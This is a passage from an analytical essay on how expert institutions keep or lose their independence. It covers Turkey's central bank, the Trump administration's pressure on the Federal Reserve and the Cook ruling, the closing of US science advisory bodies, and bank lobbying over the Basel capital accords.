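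| November 2020 | Erdoğan dismissed Murat Uysal after the currency fell sharply | 14 percent |
| March 2021 | Erdoğan dismissed Naci Ağbal two days after he raised the rate to 19 percent | 16 percent |
| October 2022 | Şahap Kavcıoğlu, the next governor, had cut the rate to 10.5 percent | 85 percent |
| May 2024 | Under two later governors, the bank had raised the rate to 50 percent | 75 percent |
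| December 2025 | The bank had begun cautious cuts | 31 percent |

Energy prices also rose around the world in 2022, but inflation in the euro area peaked at less than 11 percent, so they explain only a small part of Turkey's 85 percent.

The lira fell by as much as 15 percent in the first hours of trading after Ağbal's dismissal. Erdoğan persisted, spending foreign currency to support the lira and promising to compensate savers if it fell further. He changed course only after winning re-election in May 2023, when the central bank had nearly run out of foreign currency. He appointed a finance minister whom investors respected, Mehmet Şimşek. The bank began raising rates, but Erdoğan kept the power to dismiss its governor.

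Turkish voters re-elected Erdoğan when official inflation was about 40 percent, which weakens the case that the public will defend a central bank. But many had other reasons for their choice, and he had raised wages and pensions before the vote.

SUERF's *Populism and central bank independence*, which uses data on about 60 countries, points out that a government can also weaken a central bank without replacing its governor, by changing the bank's legal mandate or making it harder to resist pressure. Argentina's government did both. The bank's governor resigned in 2010 after the government began spending the bank's reserves, and in 2012 a new law made it easier for the government to borrow from the bank.

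### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

The Fed is much harder for a president to control. Its seven governors serve staggered fourteen-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". Its budget does not depend on Congress. A committee of twelve, made up of the governors and five presidents of regional reserve banks, sets interest rates. A president who could replace governors at will would control seven of those twelve votes.

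President Trump spent months in 2025 demanding that the Federal Reserve cut interest rates. That August the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency accused Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whose term runs to 2038, of committing mortgage fraud before she joined. Cook denies it. Five days later Trump wrote that he was firing her. No president had ever tried to fire a Fed governor. She sued, and a federal court let her stay in office while the case continued.

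The administration also put pressure on Jerome Powell, the Fed's chairman. According to CBS News, he revealed in January 2026 that federal prosecutors had sent the Fed grand-jury subpoenas in a criminal inquiry into the renovation of its headquarters. In March a judge threw out the subpoenas. Fortune's *Sen. Thom Tillis says he’s ready to move ahead with confirming Warsh* (2026) quotes the judge's view that their purpose was "to harass and pressure Powell to resign". A prosecutor had admitted in a closed hearing that the government had found no evidence of a crime.

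On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cook by 5 votes to 4 in *Trump v. Cook*. The majority held that a governor is entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that courts can review the president's reasons. It also required a "substantial threshold" for cause. Otherwise a president could use any past misstep as a pretext, and governors would know this when they voted.

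Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the Court did not decide whether the mortgage allegations are true or would justify removing Cook. Trump could try again with a better procedure, and in October he did, with a memo creating a committee to investigate her, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). All three members, including his top economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, hold posts in his administration. According to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), Cook's lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision Trump had already made. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) gives the date of the hearing as December 14.

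Trump chose a new Fed chairman, Kevin Warsh, but interest rates have not fallen. ABC News' *Trump says Federal Reserve chair Warsh reached out to praise economic growth* (2026) reports that the Fed raised its main rate in September to about 3.9 percent, its first increase in three years, and that investors expected another in December. Prices excluding food and energy had risen 3.3 percent in a year, above the Fed's 2 percent target. Warsh speaks with Trump more often than Powell did, and Trump has blamed the rest of the committee for the increase. Powell has stayed on as a governor, which keeps Trump from filling his seat.

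A chairman picked by a president who wanted rate cuts has presided over a rate increase, which is fairly good evidence for Haas and Emanuel Adler's view that institutions can sustain a policy under hostile leadership. The evidence would be stronger if inflation were low, since almost any central banker would hesitate to cut rates when inflation is above target and rising.

### Who defended the Fed

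The courts did the most to protect the Fed, but they did not defend expert agencies in general. On the same day as the Cook decision, the Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overturning a decades-old precedent (Mueller 2026, *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor*). The trade commission also had specialists, fixed terms and a law that protected its members, so expertise cannot explain why the Fed alone kept its protection.

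The majority relied on history, treating the Fed as the successor to the national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, which presidents did not control. Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025) reports that the Court had already called the Fed a "quasi-private entity" unlike other agencies in a May 2025 order. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two June rulings.

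Fear of how investors would react may also have mattered. The majority did not want to cast doubt on one of the world's most important financial institutions. In Courthouse News' *With Fed independence on the line, Supreme Court left no room*, Thomas Berry of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said Chief Justice John Roberts may have had the two opinions released together to spare markets half an hour of uncertainty. Berry was speculating about Roberts's motives, but nobody would have worried about a market crash over the trade commission. This difference between the agencies and the historical one would both favor treating the Fed differently, so we cannot tell from the rulings which mattered more.

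Investors' reactions to political pressure have been mixed. In April 2025 American stocks and the dollar fell sharply after Trump attacked Powell, and the next day Trump said he had no intention of firing him. The timing suggests that the fall had some effect. But *Political pressure and markets reaction* examines many episodes of pressure and finds that a typical one lowers expected interest rates by about one hundredth of a percentage point, with no detectable rise in expected inflation. Traders seem to treat a president's ordinary complaints as a weak sign that rate cuts are coming, and may react strongly only when a dismissal looks likely.

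Bond investors are also an unusual constituency because they don't lobby together or remember who helped them. They sell when they expect losses, and a government can tolerate the economic damage, as Erdoğan did for two years. Selling probably protects a central bank best where another institution, such as a court, can stop the president while the damage grows.

Some bankers did speak up, including Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, who said in January 2026 that weakening the Fed's independence would probably raise interest rates over time. His remark fits Posen's theory about bankers, although a comment to reporters and analysts takes much less effort than a campaign. The heads of the ECB, the Bank of England and several other central banks also published a statement supporting Powell, the kind of foreign solidarity Johnson describes, but they had no power over an American prosecutor.

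Congress as a whole did little, but one Republican senator, Thom Tillis, mattered a great deal. Republicans held the Senate Banking Committee by 13 seats to 11, so a single defection could produce a tie. Tillis supported Warsh but refused to let his nomination advance until the Justice Department dropped its inquiry into Powell. Prosecutors closed it on April 24, 2026, and two days later Tillis ended his opposition. He had already decided not to run for re-election, so Trump could not threaten him with a primary challenger. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the US attorney left open the possibility of resuming the inquiry. Because the Fed's protection in this case depended on one retiring senator, it may not be available next time.

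Voters were the least visible of the Fed's defenders, and no mass movement formed to protect it. Binder notes that public understanding of central banks and trust in them are low, while politicians are often good at getting their own account into the news. Many people strongly dislike inflation, which may make presidents more careful, but voters who are angry about prices could easily side with a president who promises lower rates if they also want a cheaper mortgage.

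## Two scientific advisory bodies that governments closed

A law protects the jobs of Federal Reserve governors, who make decisions. Scientists who only give advice usually have much less protection. President Nixon closed the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973, and Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Both bodies were admired, the committee for its confidential advice to the White House and the office for its public reports to Congress.

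### The president's scientists

President Truman created a science advisory committee in the Office of Defense Mobilization in 1951. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and a month later President Eisenhower moved the committee into the White House. James Killian, the president of MIT, became its chairman and Eisenhower's full-time science adviser.

Primack and von Hippel, in *Advice and Dissent* (1974), report that the committee had eighteen scientists and engineers, who served staggered four-year terms and met two days a month. Several hundred more scientists sat on its panels. Because an agency that wants money for a weapon is a poor judge of whether it will work, the committee's main job was to check what federal agencies told the president.

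The committee was influential at first. Stever (2002), an engineer who later served as science adviser himself, credits Eisenhower's scientists in his memoir, *In War and Peace*, with helping to create NASA and with first proposing what became the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The Atomic Energy Commission had urged Eisenhower to continue nuclear tests, but in April 1958 the committee advised him that a halt would favor the United States. He soon proposed that Soviet and Western scientists study how to detect secret tests, and both countries stopped testing later that year. Protests against fallout were also pushing him toward a halt, so the scientists deserve only part of the credit.

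Science advisers kept two presidents from building a missile defense. Eisenhower turned one down after consulting his advisers. Kennedy criticized that decision during his 1960 campaign, but once he took office his own advisers convinced him that the technology was not ready.

### How the committee lost the president

Stever thinks the committee was losing influence well before Nixon closed it. Under Kennedy, the National Security Council hired many more staff and took over defense questions, which the scientists knew best. The science adviser also had to deal with new subjects such as food and car emissions, where physics answered far fewer questions. Lyndon Johnson then lost confidence in his scientists during the Vietnam War.

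In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara brought every past and current presidential science adviser and Pentagon director of research to meet President Johnson. All but the current Pentagon director advised against deploying a missile defense, but Johnson decided to deploy one anyway. When McNamara announced the decision, he cited their opposition to a large system aimed at the Soviet Union. Primack and von Hippel point out that he did not mention that six of the seven had also opposed the small system he was announcing. Their advice was confidential, which let him disclose only the part that supported the decision.

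Some of the scientists then took their case to the public. In March 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published an article in *Scientific American* on the weaknesses of missile defenses. In *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”*, Garwin describes the article as a public summary of their work on the committee's panels. Several former advisers testified during the Senate's 1969 dispute over missile defense.

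Nixon had also asked Garwin to lead a review of the supersonic transport, a passenger jet that Boeing was designing largely with government money. The White House kept the report secret. Representative Henry Reuss wanted to see it, and in April 1970 Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wrote to him that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the report was "highly critical". Primack and von Hippel think DuBridge meant to mislead Reuss. Garwin testified against the plane in Congress, which stopped funding it in March 1971. Two environmentalists sued for the report, and the White House released it that August.

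Nixon won re-election in November 1972. That autumn the committee met to discuss how to improve its relations with the president and learned that he was disbanding it. Stever arrived late, as the physicist Luis Alvarez was coming out of the room, and Alvarez said, "We've been fired". In January 1973 Stever told Nixon's budget director that the president still needed such a committee, and the director replied that he would not get one.

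Stever calls it simplistic to blame the committee's closure on the missile defense dispute alone. He is probably right. A president who relied on the committee would have had a reason to tolerate some public criticism from its members, but Nixon was already getting his technical advice on missile defense from the Pentagon.

### What the law did not protect

Nixon could end the committee without anyone's permission because no statute had created it. According to the Congressional Research Service, he accepted the members' routine resignations and appointed nobody to replace them.

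The science adviser's staff, the Office of Science and Technology, had slightly more protection. Nixon had to send Congress a reorganization plan to abolish it, and Congress had sixty days to object. Congress did not object, which left Stever, who was running the National Science Foundation, "close to shock". He recalls one congressman telling him, "I guess the president can organize his White House any way he wants". Stever became science adviser as well, but at first he had to reach Nixon through the treasury secretary.

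In 1976 Congress passed a law creating the Office of Science and Technology Policy, whose director needs Senate confirmation. Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, wanted the office established by statute. A president can no longer abolish it alone, but he can ignore it, since the law does not require him to make the director one of his senior assistants. Donald Trump had no confirmed director for the first two years of his first term. Congress cut the office's funding by about a third in 2012.

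The law did not bring back a permanent committee of outside scientists. Presidents now set up their own committees by executive order, and each lasts as long as a president wants it.

### An office for Congress

Members of Congress had complained since the early 1960s that they depended on the president's experts. Representative Chuck Mosher said in 1972 that they were "constantly outmanned and outgunned". That October Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study the likely effects of new technologies. Its governing board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. Most of its studies began with a request from a committee chair.

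The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) gives the office's budget as $2 million in its first year and $21.3 million in 1995. Congress capped the office's permanent staff at 143 in its last decade, and contractors brought the total to about 200. The office produced roughly 750 reports, background papers and other documents on subjects from energy to health care. Its staff laid out options without recommending one. If a committee chair had asked about the salty wells in the aquifer example, the office might have compared a pumping cap, a desalination plant and a tax on water, with the costs of each.

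Critics complained that the reports took too long, sometimes eighteen months or more, and reached members of Congress after they had voted. Some Republicans also thought the office favored Democrats, who controlled the House until 1995. The journalist Donald Lambro wrote in 1980 that the office's reports always matched the views of Senator Edward Kennedy, an early member of the board.

The charge of bias grew after 1984, when the office published a skeptical study of Reagan's missile shield by the physicist Ashton Carter. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the office's staff of trying to discredit the shield and said the study had disclosed sensitive information. Experts from the missile defense program and a weapons laboratory also questioned the study's accuracy. The office's director, Jack Gibbons, asked three analysts to review the study, and they advised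 him not to withdraw it. Heritage replied that the three had been unsympathetic to missile defense from the start. Four years later Senator Jesse Helms called the office's work on the subject "both pernicious and distorted".

The United States never built the shield Reagan described, which supports Carter. Heritage's paper also praised the office's quality controls and said Congress needed such an office. The office's reputation had suffered from the dispute, but not every conservative had turned against it.

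### The vote to close it

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, including Congress's own staff. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of Congress's budget, proposed ending funding for the Office of Technology Assessment. He admitted that it had "done a good job" but argued that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending, could do the same work.

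The office's best-known defenders in the House were Republicans. Amo Houghton proposed an amendment to move most of its analysts and money to the Congressional Research Service, and Henry Hyde spoke for the plan, which would have cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduced the budget from $22 million to $15 million. According to the Congressional Research Service's history, the House rejected the amendment, but the Senate committee that received the bill reported at the time that the House had adopted it. The committee objected that the merger would harm the Research Service. In the Senate, the Democrat Daniel Inouye argued that auditors could not replace scientists. The final law included no transfer and gave the office $3.6 million to close down.

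### Neutral and without defenders

The political scientist Bruce Bimber, who studied the office while it was running, argues in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* that the way an institution divides power affects how its experts behave. A president wants advisers who will help him win, so advisers who depend on him have reason to be loyal. Members of Congress disagree with one another, and the minority may control the budget after the next election, so experts who work for all of them are safest if they take no side.

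The office gradually learned to avoid controversy. Congress disliked where an earlier director, Russell Peterson, was taking it, and he soon left. Gibbons took over in 1979 and kept the staff away from controversy as far as he could. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) cites a 1991 project by two think tanks, one conservative and one closer to the center, which found that members of both parties considered the office highly credible, largely because it avoided taking firm positions.

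Yet Bimber found that the OTA's reputation for neutrality won it few committed defenders. A neutral report rarely helped a member pass a bill, because the bill's opponents could quote it too. Nor did Congress need the OTA for its daily work. The Congressional Budget Office is also supposed to be neutral, but the law requires it to estimate the cost of most bills that committees approve. Committee chairs would notice within days if that office closed, whereas closing the OTA would mean missing a report due the following year.

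A competing explanation is that the office's neutrality failed to protect it because too few Republicans believed in that neutrality. A 2004 article in The New Atlantis attributed Republican opposition to reviving the office mainly to the belief that it was biased. Packard's praise for its staff fits Bimber's argument better, although a politician closing an office has reason to be polite about it. Timing also mattered, because many Republicans elected in 1994 had never used the office, and the new majority needed cuts it could announce quickly.

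### Attempts to bring it back

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office by funding it. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final budget law left the money out. R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* reports that conservatives in particular still had doubts about the office's methods and political baggage.

Congress instead gradually gave the work to its auditing agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 2001 it set aside up to $500,000 for a trial study, which covered the use of fingerprints and similar identification at the border. GAO set up a separate science and technology team in 2019, with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. Between 2002 and early 2020, GAO published 16 technology assessments. The older office's total of 750 is much larger, though the two figures are not directly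 comparable because the 750 included many short papers.

In October 2019 a panel from the National Academy of Public Administration advised Congress to strengthen the GAO team. It did not evaluate reopening the old office, and panel member Michael McCord explained that Congress had chosen not to reopen it for 25 years. He doubted that support for a revived office would last.

Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) argues that the new team will grow if committees come to rely on it. The small team is also harder to single out for elimination because it is part of GAO, which had about 3,250 employees in 2019. But Congress gave GAO the job of assessing technology through instructions in the reports that accompany its budget bills, not through a law, and a later Congress can easily change those instructions.

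### One patron or many

| | President's Science Advisory Committee | Office of Technology Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The president's decision | A 1972 statute |
| Whom it served | One president at a time | Committees of both houses, under a board from both parties |
| Size | 18 part-time members and a small staff | About 200 people and $22 million a year |
| Kind of advice | Confidential, often with a recommendation | Public, with choices but no recommendation |
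| Before the end | Some members opposed the president in public | A new majority wanted to cut Congress's staff |
| How it ended | Nixon accepted resignations and named no successors | Congress stopped the money |

The two cases suggest a trade-off. Advisers who publicly criticize the government they advise may lose their posts, but if they stay neutral, nobody may fight to keep those posts. Mervis describes a related problem in *Mr. President, What About...?*, a report on a meeting of past science advisers. Presidents want confidential advice, but advisers' authority depends on public trust in their expertise.

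Nixon's science advisers probably made the better choice by speaking out. They had already lost most of their influence over him, and Congress canceled the supersonic transport. But later presidents had no standing group of outside scientists to tell them when a favored weapon would not work. An advisory body can also stay neutral and survive. The Congressional Budget Office has done so because Congress needs its estimates to pass laws.

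### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

US federal agencies have hundreds of advisory committees, made up mostly of unpaid outside experts. In February 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to shrink the federal bureaucracy, and the committee closures that followed were the largest in decades. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* (2026), which reprints an analysis by the journal Nature, counts more than 100 closed committees at science agencies. The health department closed 77 in 2025, compared with two in the 2024 fiscal year, and NASA closed six of its eleven. NPR's *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say* (2026) cites a higher count of 150 by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. One of the closed committees, on long COVID, had never met.

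The White House called the closed committees "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective". Carrie Wolinetz, who used to manage advisory panels at the National Institutes of Health, agrees that some panels outlive their purpose. But according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip* (2025), the administration closed almost a third of about 160 committees across the government against the advice of the agencies that oversaw them.

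As in 1973, legal status mattered. According to the American Institute of Physics, senior officials can close a committee that no law requires, but cannot easily close one that Congress created. They can still replace its members or stop calling meetings. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., fired all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines and appointed replacements who, according to medical organizations, included vaccine skeptics.

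On April 24, 2026, the administration fired all 22 members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation. Congress created the board in 1950, and only Congress can dissolve it. The White House said a 2021 Supreme Court decision raised doubts about the members' appointments, since the Senate does not confirm them.

The board's case weakens the idea that quiet advisers are safer. Scientists had criticized its members for not protesting loudly enough as the administration cut the foundation. Its chair, Victor McCrary, said they had lobbied Congress and industry on the foundation's behalf. Another dismissed member, Marvi Matos Rodriguez, agreed with the critics in Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*: "We should have been speaking up all along." Keivan Stassun, also dismissed, suspects that the administration wanted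 to stop the board from lobbying for the next year's budget, in which case the members may have lost their posts because they lobbied.

Some closed or altered committees did have outside defenders. The American Academy of Pediatrics sued over the vaccine committee, and in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked Kennedy's appointments because they probably broke a law requiring advisory panels to be fairly balanced. His department later rewrote the committee's charter to focus on vaccine risks. Two environmental and science groups won a similar case in January against the Energy Department, which had secretly asked five critics of mainstream climate science to write a report.

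These lawsuits relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires balanced membership and open meetings. Judges can use the act against a biased or secret panel, but it does not force an agency to keep a panel it no longer wants. Former members of the Census Bureau's scientific committee, which the Commerce Department closed in March 2025, now meet without the government and publish their recommendations, which the bureau can ignore.

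## Bank capital rules and the banks that helped write them

Bank supervisors write rules that banks have to follow, whereas the science advisers could only make recommendations. Governments have kept the supervisors' main international body, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, for more than fifty years. Its critics worry mainly about its independence, because they think the largest banks shaped many of its rules.

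Central bankers set up the Basel Committee in 1974 at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, Switzerland, where they already met. For most of its history its members came from about a dozen rich countries. It meets in private and has no legal power, so countries have to turn its agreements, the Basel accords, into national rules.

### What a capital rule does

Most of the money a bank lends is owed to depositors and other lenders. The rest is its capital, largely shareholders' money, and losses come out of it first. Suppose a bank funds a $100 loan with $92 of deposits and $8 of capital. If the borrower pays back only $95, the shareholders lose $5 and the depositors lose nothing. With $1.20 of capital, the same loss would leave the bank $3.80 short of what it owes.

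Banks usually want to hold less capital than supervisors would like. Borrowed money is cheaper for them, partly because of tax rules and partly because lenders expect governments to rescue a big bank. Holding less capital also raises the return on it. A loan that earns about $1 a year returns 12.5 percent if the bank holds $8 of capital against it, but 83 percent if the bank holds $1.20.

The Basel rules set the capital a bank must hold against a loan by multiplying the loan's size by a risk weight and then by a minimum ratio, traditionally 8 percent. A $100 loan needs $8 of capital at a risk weight of 100 percent, $4 at 50 percent, and $1.20 at 15 percent.

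It therefore matters a lot who chooses the weight. The first accord, in 1988, gave every loan to a company a weight of 100 percent. The second, in 2004, let large banks estimate for themselves how likely a borrower was to default, and a formula turned the estimate into a weight. The table shows the rounded weights the formula gives for a company loan with two and a half years left, assuming the bank would lose 45 percent of the money in a default.

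| Share of such borrowers the bank expects to default each year | Risk weight | Capital for a $100 loan | Loans that $8 of capital can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 percent | 100 percent | $8.00 | $100 |
| 0.25 percent | 50 percent | $4.00 | $200 |
| 0.03 percent | 15 percent | $1.20 | $667 |

It is hard to tell from experience whether the second or third row is right. A bank with 1,000 such borrowers should expect two or three defaults a year at the higher rate and about one every three years at the lower. Even if the higher rate is correct, there is about an 8 percent chance that nobody defaults in a given year. Several years in a row without defaults are also common, because defaults cluster in recessions. A bank that wants the lower number can often support it with accurate records, and a supervisor who doubts the number has to argue from the same records.

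### The accord of 1988

In the early 1980s, several developing countries could not repay their loans from Western banks. According to an account published by the Cato Institute, Congress agreed to spend public money on the problem but demanded that American banks hold more capital. The banks objected that this would help foreign competitors, especially Japanese banks. Congress then tied the increase to an international agreement.

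Ethan Kapstein's *Between power and purpose* (1992) examines how the agreement came about. Central bankers agreed that a run on one international bank could cause a global catastrophe, but at first they did not agree on what to do about it. They began without the common policy enterprise that Haas's definition requires, so Kapstein does not argue that they were an epistemic community. He attributes the common standard to the political power and shared purpose of the United States and Britain, which announced their own joint standard in January 1987. Other countries' banks needed to do business in New York and London, so their supervisors had good reason to join.

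Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, give the supervisors less credit. They argue that American politicians wanted the accord as a way out of a difficulty at home, whereas scholars often assume that governments create international rules to solve a shared problem. Oatley and Nabors call the result "redistributive cooperation", an agreement that takes from some members to benefit others. In their view, the other governments agreed only after the United States had used its power in financial markets to make the old arrangement unavailable.

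Both accounts fit the order of events, since Congress had asked for an international deal before the committee had one to offer. They explain why a deal happened better than they explain its contents. Any uniform standard would have answered the American banks' complaint, and supervisors chose risk weights and a ratio of 8 percent. The deal also helped American banks less than they might have hoped, because Japanese banks could count as capital part of the gains on shares they owned.

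### How large banks got their own models

By the late 1990s banks had learned to work around the first accord. It required the same capital for a loan to a solid, famous company as for a customer's overdraft, so a bank could move into riskier lending without holding more capital. A bank could also bundle loans into securities and move them off its books, a practice called securitization. In September 1998 the committee announced a review. It promised to keep at least the existing level of capital in the banking system, to treat banks fairly and to cover more kinds of risk.

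Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, argues that the resulting accord, Basel II, missed all three aims because the largest banks got to the negotiations first. Their lobby, the Institute of International Finance (IIF) in Washington, represented major American and European banks and had been asking supervisors to accept banks' internal risk models since November 1997, before the review began.

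Supervisors were skeptical at first. Bank of England economists reported "significant hurdles" to using the banks' own ratings, and two Federal Reserve economists found that large American banks' rating systems were less advanced than people had assumed. The committee's first draft, in 1999, gave the idea a few paragraphs. The IIF published a report on the strength of the models in February 2000 and pressed the committee in private. By mid-2000 every member of the committee had accepted the idea, and its working group on credit risk was drafting the details with the IIF.

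Most other banks learned of the change from the second draft, in 2001. "We didn't get involved until what turned out to be a late stage," an official of an American community banks' association told Lall. Small banks in Japan and the United States complained that they could not afford such models, and the central banks of India and China raised similar objections. By then the large banks had spent heavily on new systems and the committee was under pressure to finish. When five developing countries protested at a closed meeting in 2002, the committee's chairman accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".

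In 2006, one of the committee's own trial calculations estimated that banks using the most advanced models would need up to 26.7 percent less capital, while banks on the standard method would need 1.7 percent more. An American study found that the typical bank using these models could cut its Tier 1 capital, the kind that absorbs losses best, by 31 percent.

The same thing happened with securities made from bundled loans. In 1999 the committee proposed a risk weight of 20 percent for those with the top credit rating, which meant $1.60 of capital for every $100. The IIF and a European securitization lobby called the proposals too strict. The final accord lowered the weight to 7 percent, or 56 cents, for banks using models and kept it at 20 percent for banks on the standard method. Securities of this kind caused some of the largest losses in the financial crisis that began in 2007.

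The committee had made an earlier concession on trading risk. In 1993 it proposed a standard charge for losses from changing market prices. The IIF wanted banks to use "value at risk" models instead, which estimate a loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. The committee accepted the models in 1995, although its own test had found that different models gave very different answers for the same portfolio. In one quarter around the time of Russia's default in 1998, the American bank Bankers Trust exceeded its estimate on five days, when it should have expected less than one. The committee still included the models in Basel II.

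World Politics Review's *Regulating Finance* concludes that the crisis exposed the limits of relying on banks' own models and data, since major banks entered it with little capital and too much debt. That is fair for trading risk, where banks had used approved models for about a decade, but the crisis was a weaker test of the credit models. European banks had barely begun to use them when it started, and American regulators, alarmed by the trial calculations, had delayed them and kept a separate limit on total borrowing.

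### How much did the banks decide?

Kevin Young reached a more cautious conclusion about the same negotiations in *Transnational regulatory capture* (2012), which drew on archives and interviews with participants. He found that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the committee but did not always influence it, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. Stricter rules may benefit a bank that already has an expensive risk department if they require every other bank to have one too.

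The disagreement comes partly from how the two scholars set up their studies. Lall started with the places where Basel II fell short of the committee's aims and traced each one back through the committee's papers, press reports and interviews. He compared the first proposal, the industry's request and the final rule on internal ratings, derivatives, trading models and securitization. The industry got roughly what it wanted on all four. This is a good way to find out how a concession happened, but it cannot show how often lobbying worked, because it would leave out requests that the committee refused.

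Young's earlier thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (Young 2010), started instead with lobbying campaigns aimed at the committee and at national regulators in Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. He used statistics and a method for finding which combinations of conditions go with success. No single condition was enough for a campaign to succeed. It took a particular combination, which he calls highly fragile, and disagreement among businesses strongly affected the outcome.

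The two findings are compatible. Lall argues persuasively that the banks won the largest concession, and the order of events supports him, because supervisors were skeptical until the banks lobbied and then reversed their position. Young argues persuasively against treating that victory as typical. Counting campaigns also has a weakness, because twenty small defeats may matter less to a bank than one rule worth billions of dollars.

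Neither design fully separates influence from agreement. Commain (2022), who examined 29 issues in the next accord, counts influence only where a rule changed, a group had wanted that change, and a causal chain connects the two. If supervisors came to believe in models for their own reasons, the case would meet the first two conditions but not the third.

### Why supervisors came to agree with banks

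Lall thinks the largest banks moved first because they had personal ties to the committee's chairmen. Peter Cooke, the Bank of England official who chaired the committee from 1977 to 1988, also helped to found the IIF. Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa, who chaired it in the mid-1990s, knew the IIF's managing director, Charles Dallara, well. After meeting at a social occasion in March 1995, they set up confidential talks between banks and supervisors, and the committee accepted trading models within months. William McDonough, who was chairman during almost all the work on Basel II, had spent 22 years at a Chicago bank and was also a close friend of Dallara's.

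People also moved between regulators and the industry in both directions. Patricia Jackson, one of the Bank of England economists who had reported hurdles to internal ratings in 1998, later chaired the IIF's working group on ratings. Marc Saidenberg lobbied for Merrill Lynch until 2008 and then helped write the next accord as an official of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Lall picked out these people, so their careers don't show how common such moves were. *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution*, a collective biography of the committee's members from the 1970s on, found that some took their experience to private companies while others spent their careers in their home central banks.

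The IIF needed more than friendship to persuade the committee on a technical question, and it had an argument that supervisors were ready to accept. The committee itself wanted capital to follow risk more closely, and the banks had the most detailed method for measuring risk. Supervisors and bank risk managers had also learned the same statistics and read the same research. The small banks mostly argued that the rule was unfair to them, which did not answer the claim that the models measured risk better.

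Supervisors also needed the banks' records, because only a bank knows how its borrowers have behaved. The committee relied on banks to estimate how each draft would affect their capital. One former member of the committee told Lall that the industry had convinced supervisors that credit derivatives needed less capital, which the crisis showed to be false. The former member added that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks."

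Supervisors and risk managers looked like one epistemic community because they shared a causal belief, a way of testing models against past losses and a policy aim. But Haas expected members to withdraw from the debate when evidence undermined their causal beliefs. The trading models failed badly in 1998, and Lall found that nobody on the committee questioned their use the next year. By Haas's standard, the banks' experts behaved more like an interest group, and the supervisors either missed this or avoided seeing it.

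National loyalty is a simpler explanation for some of this. *The political economy of financial regulation*, a study of leaked committee votes on Basel II and III, finds that a regulator is 30 percent more likely to oppose a rule if the country's leading bank opposes it. This could be capture, or the regulator could sincerely think that what hurts the country's biggest bank will hurt its economy. Either way, it is hard to treat the committee's members as neutral experts.

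### After the crash

The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 made bank capital a public issue. Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, took charge, and in September 2009 they told the committee to write stricter rules by the end of 2010. The committee published its proposals for Basel III in December 2009. Dallara complained that "political forces are driving the reform agenda" and that central bankers had lost influence. His lobby's preference for dealing with experts is fairly good evidence for Culpepper's view that business does better when few people are watching.

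Public interest faded before the drafting was finished. Economies began to grow again in 2010, and the details went back to the committee's closed working groups. In June the IIF warned that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut output in the United States, Japan and the euro area by 3.1 percent by 2015 and destroy more than nine million jobs. The committee's own study estimated a loss of 0.38 percent over five years, about an eighth of the IIF's figure. A month after that study appeared, regulators settled on a minimum well below what some of their own economists wanted. Three economists at the Bank of England later argued for a ratio at least twice as high as that minimum.

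Jacques de Larosière, the former head of the Bank of France, shows how quickly opinions could change after the crisis. In February 2009 he published a report for the European Union that said banks needed more and better capital. By October he was leading a group at the IIF and warning that the planned ratios, added together, could be "lethal" to the economy. He may have been sincere both times, since someone can want more capital and still think regulators are adding too many rules at once.

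Lall (2011) called Basel III another failure, which now looks too harsh. The minimum for core capital rose from 2 percent of risk-weighted assets to 4.5 percent, or 7 percent with a new buffer, and the committee tightened the definition of what counts as capital. It also added a limit on total borrowing that ignores risk weights, to guard against overly optimistic risk models. Before the crisis, some large banks reported capital of 10 percent of risk-weighted assets that amounted to only 2 percent of their total assets, an average risk weight of 20 percent. Lall expected the borrowing limit and an extra capital requirement for the largest banks to remain optional, but both later became binding.

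The pressure of 2008 and 2009 did lead to new rules, though they were weaker than first proposed and phased in more slowly, with full compliance not required until 2019. The rules that elected leaders had asked for by name survived best, while banks had more success changing definitions and deadlines. For example, they persuaded the committee to count more kinds of bonds toward the emergency reserves that banks must be able to sell quickly.

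### The American endgame

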